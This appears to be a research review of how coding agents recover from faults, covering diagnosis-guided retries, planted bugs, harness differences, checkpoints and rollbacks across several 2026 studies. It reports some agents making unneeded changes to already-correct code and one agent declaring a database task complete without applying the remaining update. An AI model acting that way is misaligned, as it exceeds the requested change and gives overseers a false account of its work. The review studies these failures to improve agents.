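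The researchers gave an agent running on Qwen3.5-Plus one more attempt at each of the 102 SWE-bench tasks it had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the diagnoses and summaries.

| Information for the second attempt | Tasks solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Result of the official evaluation only | 2 (1.96%) |
| Result and a summary of the AgentOps trace | 13 (12.74%) |
| Result and a summary of the LangSmith trace | 15 (14.71%) |
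| PROBE's diagnosis and instructions | 29 (28.43%) |

AgentOps and LangSmith are commercial tools that record what agents do. By these figures, knowing only that the first attempt had failed was nearly useless, and a good diagnosis helped twice as much as a general summary.

However, two successes in 102 is a suspiciously low baseline, because agents often fail a task and then solve it by luck on the next try. The repeated attempts in the replay study by Shen, Tang and colleagues imply that a plain second attempt after a failure succeeds at least 12% of the time, though that study used a different model and its tasks may have been easier. If luck alone would have solved about 12% of PROBE's cases, the two general summaries added almost nothing, but PROBE's 28% would still be well above luck.

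A correct diagnosis often didn't lead to a repair. Insufficient checking was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 83 of the 257 failed runs, which also include office workflows and repairs of online services. PROBE identified that cause in 81 of those 83 runs, and the agent then solved 21. Telling an agent that it should have checked its work gives it a reason to run more tests but doesn't provide the missing test.

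### Why these rates don't compare with unprompted recovery

GPT-6-Luna succeeded in 50.0% of its attempts when it received only the failure information. GPT-6-Sol recovered on 33.5% of the DeepSWE tasks when it inherited faulty work without any warning. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to credit the failure report with the 16.5-point difference.

Jiang and colleagues kept only failures that the original agent later fixed in the same run, so each one was known to be fixable by an agent. Their patches add a median of 265 lines, compared with 1,164 in SWE-Residual. The broken behaviour had also worked before the patch, so a repair agent could look up the old code in the project's history. An agent in SWE-Residual often has to build something that never existed. The two studies also used different models.

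PROBE's rates may instead understate how well its method works, because they cover only tasks that the same agent had just failed, which removes most of the easy ones. The method behind its 28.43% rate could be better than one that scores 50% on a fresh set of tasks.

As in Breakpoint's discovery mode, a failure report also means the agent doesn't have to notice the fault itself. An agent that repairs half of reported faults but would notice only 60% of them by itself would recover from about 30% unprompted. A score on reported faults doesn't show whether the agent would notice 60% of them or 10%. The report usually helps the agent find the fault too. A list of failing tests helps more than a bare warning, so scores based on different kinds of report aren't comparable.

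### Isolating the effect of tests

To measure what tests contribute, researchers would have to change only the repository's tests and keep the fault, the agent, the request and the hidden tests the same. For the page bug, they could plant `items // size + 1` in three copies of the repository. The first copy would have no tests. The second would have passing tests for the page templates that never call `page_count`. The third would have those same tests and a failing one that requires `page_count(100, 20)` to equal 5.

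Comparing the copy with the failing test to the copy without tests would show how much a relevant test helps. Comparing the copy with only irrelevant tests to the copy without tests would show whether passing but irrelevant tests do harm. The one-dump case suggests that they might, but nobody ran Gemini on the same inherited code with the passing tests removed, so it might have submitted even without them.

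An agent could learn from the failing test both what the code should do and that it currently fails to do it, and the design has to separate these two effects. Reading the test file is enough to learn that 100 results should give 5 pages. The researchers could remove this advantage by stating the requirement in the request for all three copies. They would also have to decide whether the agent runs the tests itself or the harness runs them at set points and shows it the output. If the agent runs them, the experiment measures whether agents look for evidence as well as whether they use it. Recording when an agent first saw the failure and whether it then changed the faulty line would separate the two.

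If about half the runs succeed, the experiment would need roughly 390 independent runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in success rate between two copies. Using the same tasks in all three copies would reduce that number. The researchers should also run the three copies without the planted fault, in case the extra files affect the agent in some other way.

No published study appears to run all three versions, though several cover part of the design. SWE-Touch plants the same edits for every model but leaves the tests unchanged. Breakpoint's discovery mode and SyncMind always include failing tests, so the agent never lacks evidence. FeedbackEval varies the evidence, but only after telling the model that the code is faulty.

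The closest result on removing tests comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues. Qwen3-Coder-30B did about as well as usual in their missing-package condition, but the requests in those tasks described the bug, and the code contained no second fault that a test could have revealed.

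## How results differ between agent harnesses

A recovery score depends on both the model and the harness. Tan and colleagues ran every model in SWE-Touch in one harness, and Li and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark in SWE-Residual, so neither study separates the model's effect from the harness's. MiniMax M2.7, for example, might lose fewer tasks to planted edits in a harness that reports changed files. Testing this would require running each model in several harnesses with the same faults, which no published study appears to do. The available evidence comes from comparisons of harnesses on ordinary tasks and from experiments that change one feature of a harness.

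### Features that could change recovery

Suppose again that the agent has written `math.ceil(items / size)` and an experimenter has replaced it with `items // size + 1`. Whether the agent sees the new line depends partly on how the harness displays code. One harness might show the changed lines and their surroundings after every edit, so an agent that edits the next function would see the planted line too. In a harness with only a shell, an edit command often prints nothing, and the agent has to print the file to see the code. In SWE-Touch, Claude Opus 4.8 failed its Django task after a search that printed only the matching lines and not the planted block beneath them.

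A harness can also report that a file has changed. In the document experiment by Liu and colleagues, a short alert recovered some of the lost answers, and a stronger alert that showed the change recovered most of them. Nobody seems to have tested such alerts on planted bugs in code, where an agent would also have to judge whether the change was wrong.

Trimming the context could help or hurt recovery. If the harness removes the old copy of `page_count`, the agent has to open the file again and will see the planted line. If it removes the output that showed an empty sixth page, the agent loses its best clue.

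Step limits affect scores because an agent that finds the fault one step before the limit scores the same as one that never noticed it. But longer runs aren't always better, because they also give an agent more time to undo its own correct work.

A harness may let the agent return to an earlier state. Git alone works poorly for this on the page bug because the agent hasn't committed its correct formula. Restoring the file to the last commit removes both the planted line and the fix. A harness that saved a copy of the file after every edit could bring back the fix.

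### Seven models in three harnesses

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, came closest to running the same models in different harnesses, though without planted faults. They analysed 16,758 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified and on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in four programming languages. The harnesses were SWE-agent, which has special commands for viewing and editing files; OpenHands, which has tools for reading, writing and running code; and LiveSWEAgent, which has only a shell. The two weakest models are missing from the LiveSWEAgent runs because of repeated connection errors.

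For each failed run, the researchers compared the agent's actions with the reference patch. They checked, in order, whether the agent had opened at least half of the files the patch changes, read at least half of the changed functions, and edited at least half of those functions. A run that passed all three checks had found the right code but still produced a wrong patch.

On SWE-bench Verified, 60 to 69% of the failures by the five stronger models in SWE-agent and OpenHands were of this kind. The share was about the same in LiveSWEAgent (58 to 68%) for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B.

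The other two strong models failed differently with only a shell. Qwen3-Coder-480B had opened the right files but not read the right functions in 10.7% of its failures in SWE-agent and 40.3% in LiveSWEAgent. Qwen3-Coder-30B had edited the right functions in 66.7% of its failures in SWE-agent and 33.2% in LiveSWEAgent. A harness can therefore change where a model goes wrong, and the effect depends on the model.

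The comparison doesn't show which feature is responsible. Each harness ran with its own default budget and settings, so the tools, prompts and limits all differed. The percentages are also shares of failures, and a model doesn't fail the same tasks in every harness.

On PolyBench, the same five models running in SWE-agent had edited the right functions in only 21 to 33% of their failures, so the 60 to 69% figure doesn't hold there either. In most of the other failures, the models went wrong while looking for the right files or functions.

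### Correct fixes that the agent destroyed

Kim and colleagues sorted the 914 SWE-agent failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions. They call the largest group, 39.7%, coherence collapse, meaning that the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. In 266 of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but the final patch contained none of those edits. In another 97, a later edit overwrote or damaged an earlier one that resembled the reference patch.

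On the page bug, this would mean that an agent writes `math.ceil(items / size)` but, because of another concern, replaces it with `round(items / size)` before submitting.

In five of the 97 runs, the earlier edit was identical to the reference patch. The researchers submitted those five edits from the logs to the hidden tests, and all five passed. They describe this as proof that a checkpoint, which would preserve a good edit before the agent can damage it, recovers all five runs. The edits were almost certain to pass, because the benchmark's designers had already confirmed that the reference patch does. Nobody ran an agent with such a checkpoint, and the researchers picked the edits by comparing them with the reference patch, which a working harness wouldn't have.

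In real use, the harness would need another way to tell whether an edit is good. Kim and colleagues suggest freezing an edit that passes the project's existing tests. But those tests often pass even with the original bug present, so the rule could stop the agent from improving a wrong fix.

The possible gain is also small. Another 25 of the 97 edits were close to the reference patch, so at most 30 runs could be saved. The seven models made 3,500 runs on these tasks in SWE-agent, so saving all 30 would raise the average solve rate by less than one percentage point. Repeated failed edits affected more runs (266), but those runs contain no known good version to freeze.

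Coherence collapse accounted for 21.7% of the classified failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest quarter. A tighter step limit wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because agents stuck on a hard task run longer. Destroyed near-correct fixes were about equally common in runs of every length, so long contexts probably don't explain them.

The researchers tested one intervention in live runs, a hint about relevant files rather than a checkpoint. When GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of the six other models had opened on the same task, the harness told it that the file was relevant. GPT-5's solve rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%. It solved 39 tasks that it had failed without the hints, but lost 24 that it had solved. If the hints had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in twelve (p = 0.08). About half of the flagged files weren't in the reference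 patch, so the hints may sometimes have misled the model. Even hints taken from the reference patch raised the rate by only 4.6 points.

### Correct code that agents change anyway

Agents that trust faulty patches too much could be made more suspicious of existing code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) measured the harm this suspicion does when the code is already correct. Its benchmark, FixedBench, contains 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three versions. In the new version, the bug is still there. In the partly fixed version, which covers 150 tasks, the code contains a wrong or incomplete patch by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. In the already fixed version, the code contains the project's own correct patch, and the agent should change nothing except, optionally, tests, comments and documentation.

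Agents made unnecessary changes to the running code in 35 to 65% of the tasks that were already fixed. This range covers five models in four harnesses, but almost every model ran only in its matching harness, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI. A difference between two of these pairs could therefore come from the model or the harness.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.3 Codex also ran in an open-source harness called Sorcar. It correctly left the code alone in 57.6% of tasks there, compared with at most 67% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. The Codex harness therefore improved the result by at most about nine points, which is near the smallest difference that 200 tasks can distinguish from chance.

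Instructions made a much larger difference. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent left the running code unchanged, which is right when the bug is already fixed and wrong when it is only partly fixed.

| State of the code | Instructions added to the issue | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Already fixed | Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
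| Already fixed | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Already fixed | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Already fixed, no Git history or working environment | None | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Partly fixed | None | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Partly fixed | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the instructions also allowed them to stop. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what Claude did in each run. Claude recognized that the bug was gone about equally often under both instructions (79.5% and 81.0% of runs). With permission to stop, it left the code alone in nearly as many runs, but without that permission it often edited the code anyway. The labels are approximate because GPT-5.4 agreed only moderately well with people on a sample of 50 runs.

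More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left fixed code alone in 61.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a gap of 4.3 points. In the main experiment it scored 60.5% at the highest setting, so two identical runs differed by 5.3 points.

Including a test that already covered the fix raised the share of runs without needless changes to 72.7% for Claude and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. In the remaining runs, the agent made needless changes even though it could have run one test and seen that the bug was gone.

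The two models were more likely to leave a wrong patch alone than a correct one. This comparison is inexact because the wrong patches come from harder tasks, but it suggests that the agents weren't deciding based on whether the code worked. They rarely repaired the wrong patches. Claude solved 8.7% of the partly fixed tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3%, compared with 27.3% and 24.4% on the same tasks without the wrong patch. The loss of about 19 points is similar to that in SWE-Residual, though the inherited patches here came from much smaller jobs.

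Suppose 70 of 100 issues already have a correct fix and 30 have a wrong one. By a rough calculation, Claude given only the issue would needlessly change the code in about 25 of the 70 and repair about three of the 30. With permission to stop, it would make about 14 needless changes, 11 fewer, and about two repairs, one fewer. For GPT-5.4 mini, the instruction avoids about 20 needless changes and also loses about one repair. Gloaguen and colleagues present the instruction as trading one failure for another, but on these figures the trade is favourable. This is mainly because the agents repaired so few wrong patches to begin with, and an agent that was good at repair would lose more repairs.

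The figures also don't measure how much harm the needless edits do. FixedBench counts any change to running code as a failure, even if the code still works. Of Claude's runs with needless edits, 47.1% included a change that didn't affect the program's behavior, and 87.1% included a fix to something other than the reported problem. Such edits take up reviewers' time and may introduce bugs. In *Handoff Debt*, the Devstral agent broke some of the working solutions it had inherited.

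### What the tools' logs reveal

Researchers usually learn from the harness's logs whether a planted fault reached the model. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (Gao, 2026) tested whether the logs of Codex, OpenCode and Qoder contain this information.

Each tool performed a read-only audit of six small sets of project files under seven conditions, for 126 runs in total. One condition had no fault. In the others, Gao introduced a failure, such as missing instructions, a missing file, a failing command or a corrupted output file, or left the evidence about the result missing or contradictory. The agent had to report the result of a check program in an exact format and had nothing to repair, so the scores don't measure how well the tools recover from faults in code.

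The agents gave the right answer in 122 of the 126 runs. All four errors came from OpenCode, but each tool used a different model and ran each case only once, so OpenCode itself may not be the cause.

The tools' logs differed far more than their answers. Gao's software converts each tool's logs to a common format and looks for the set of instructions the agent was following and any sign of failure. It could not identify the instructions in any Codex run. It identified them in all 42 OpenCode runs but found no sign of failure in the 24 runs with a broken step. It found apparent failures in all 24 Qoder runs with a broken step, but also in all six without a fault. It located the broken step in six of Qoder's 24 cases and in none of the other tools' cases.

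Anyone counting logged errors would therefore conclude that OpenCode never encountered a fault and that Qoder encountered one every time. Gao's conversion software, rather than the tools, may cause part of the problem. Either way, researchers who compare recovery across harnesses need to record the planted faults themselves and test their recording method on runs without planted faults.

### Returning to a snapshot of the whole machine

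Some systems save earlier states so that a failed run doesn't have to start over. The most complete version saves the entire machine, including installed packages, databases and running programs. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compares this approach with starting over. Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes used in the study.

Daytona gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five Terminal-Bench tasks of medium difficulty, five times each, with a budget of one million tokens per case. One method spent the budget on three fresh attempts. The other made one attempt, saved snapshots along the way and started up to two new agents from the most promising ones. The fresh attempts solved 17 of the 25 cases, compared with 6 for the snapshot method, and did better on all five tasks. Daytona had fixed the tasks and rules in advance and had expected the snapshot method to do better.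 The result also goes against its commercial interest, which makes it more credible.

Graviet and Shah give several reasons for the poor result. The first attempt used up tokens that the later ones needed. A snapshot preserved the first agent's mistakes, and the next agent often kept working around a wrong approach instead of dropping it. The new agent also received the machine without the conversation, so it had to learn the project again. In one case, the new agent used about 190,000 tokens, compared with 90,000 for a successful fresh attempt. The system also chose snapshots by signs of activity, such as edited files and test runs, which don't show that the work is correct.

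Even the most encouraging result for snapshots is doubtful. In a follow-up on one task, reading a program file, new agents rescued 67% of the failed first attempts. Graviet and Shah compare this with a 38% success rate for fresh attempts. If 38% is the chance for a single attempt and each failed run had two continuations, two fresh attempts would have succeeded about 62% of the time, so the snapshots added only about five percentage points.

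Snapshots worked better when the useful progress was outside the project's files. In one task, the agent has to repair a warehouse service, and part of the progress sits in a database that Git doesn't track. The researchers saved the machine partway through and started new agents with 200,000 tokens each. Agents given the full snapshot solved four cases out of five, using 21,000 to 41,000 tokens in the successful runs. Agents given only the saved code changes, or a clean start, solved none.

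In the one failure with a snapshot, restoring the machine brought back the database but not the agent's knowledge of what was left to do. The agent read the remaining database update, then started the server and declared the task complete without applying the update.

The task was designed to favour snapshots, so it shows only that they help in some cases. A full snapshot is worth restoring when the saved work is correct, would take a lot of time or compute to repeat, and can't be recreated from the code changes. Usually, none of these conditions holds for a planted bug in a source file.

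### Going back by one stage of an installation

When an agent is installing a project, returning to a checkpoint works much better than starting over. In an example from *HerAgent*, an agent setting up DataHub, a data-catalogue program, installs version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript. The installation succeeds, but that version is incompatible with DataHub's web interface, and the error appears only seven commands later. Undoing the last command would leave the wrong version in place, while starting over would remove it along with the packages that had installed correctly.

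*HerAgent* groups its commands into blocks that each have one purpose, such as installing system packages or setting up a programming language. After each block, it runs a check and saves a checkpoint of the machine. When a block fails, it first tries to repair that block from the previous checkpoint. If an earlier block seems to have caused the problem, it goes back to that block and continues from there. At the end, it runs the whole sequence again in a clean environment, which exposes any repair that worked only because of leftovers on the machine.

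The researchers compared this design with simpler ones on 54 projects, using GPT-5.4 in every design. A project counted as set up if at least one of three attempts passed the benchmark's own check.

| What happens after a failure | Projects set up |
|---|---|
| Repair the failed block, or return to an earlier block | 90.7% |
| Run single commands, repair in place and add the repair to the script | 77.8% |
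| Rewrite the failed block | 74.1% |
| Run single commands and undo them after a failure | 53.7% |
| Same as the full system, but with blocks cut at arbitrary points | 48.1% |
| Rewrite the whole script | 46.3% |

Rewriting the whole script, the nearest equivalent of starting over, solved about half as many projects at a slightly higher average cost ($0.37 against $0.31). The row with arbitrary blocks shows that checkpoints have to fall at points where the system can check that a stage is complete.

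Returning to an earlier block was rare. It happened in 20 cases across four benchmarks, and 14 of those cases ended in success. Nobody restarted the 20 from scratch for comparison, so it is unknown how many would have succeeded anyway.

The advantage probably depends on the kind of work. The stages of an installation mostly build on one another, and each has a fairly clear test, such as whether the program runs and reports the right version. A bug fix seldom divides into stages like these. After the agent writes `items // size + 1`, no simple check shows whether the stage is complete and correct, and a checkpoint would save the formula whether it is right or wrong.

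### Going back to the last version that builds

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for failed builds. Its agents rebuild a whole program from its documentation and a working copy they can run but not read. One session studies the original program, another writes code, and a third compares the two programs and lists the differences for the next round of coding. After each round, the harness copies the committed code to a separate folder and compiles it there. If the build fails, the harness resets the files and starts a fresh session with a short description of the error. If the second attempt also fails, the harness returns to the last version that compiled.

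Qwen3.8-27B passed 55.7% of tests with the full system, compared with 34.9% in a single Claude Code session. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 gained only 1.3 points.

Yang and colleagues didn't test the rollback separately, but their results with different numbers of rounds suggest that it contributed little on its own. A further-trained version of the Qwen model passed 42.8% of tests in Claude Code. In the new system, it passed 43.5% after one round of coding, 54.1% after three and 56.3% after five. The first round already includes the compile check and the retry, yet it scored only 0.7 percentage points higher than Claude Code. Most of the gain came in the later rounds, which add both the comparison with the original program and much more working time.

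A compile check protects against final edits that leave a program unable to build, which would make it fail every test. Rolling back to an earlier version that builds is better than submitting the broken code, and better than starting over if that version already does much of the job. The check can't detect a program that builds but gives wrong answers. In the compiled languages that Yang and colleagues use, a missing import usually stops the build, so the check would catch it. The wrong page formula would pass the check in any language, and if the agent later broke the build while correcting that formula, the rollback would restore the bug.
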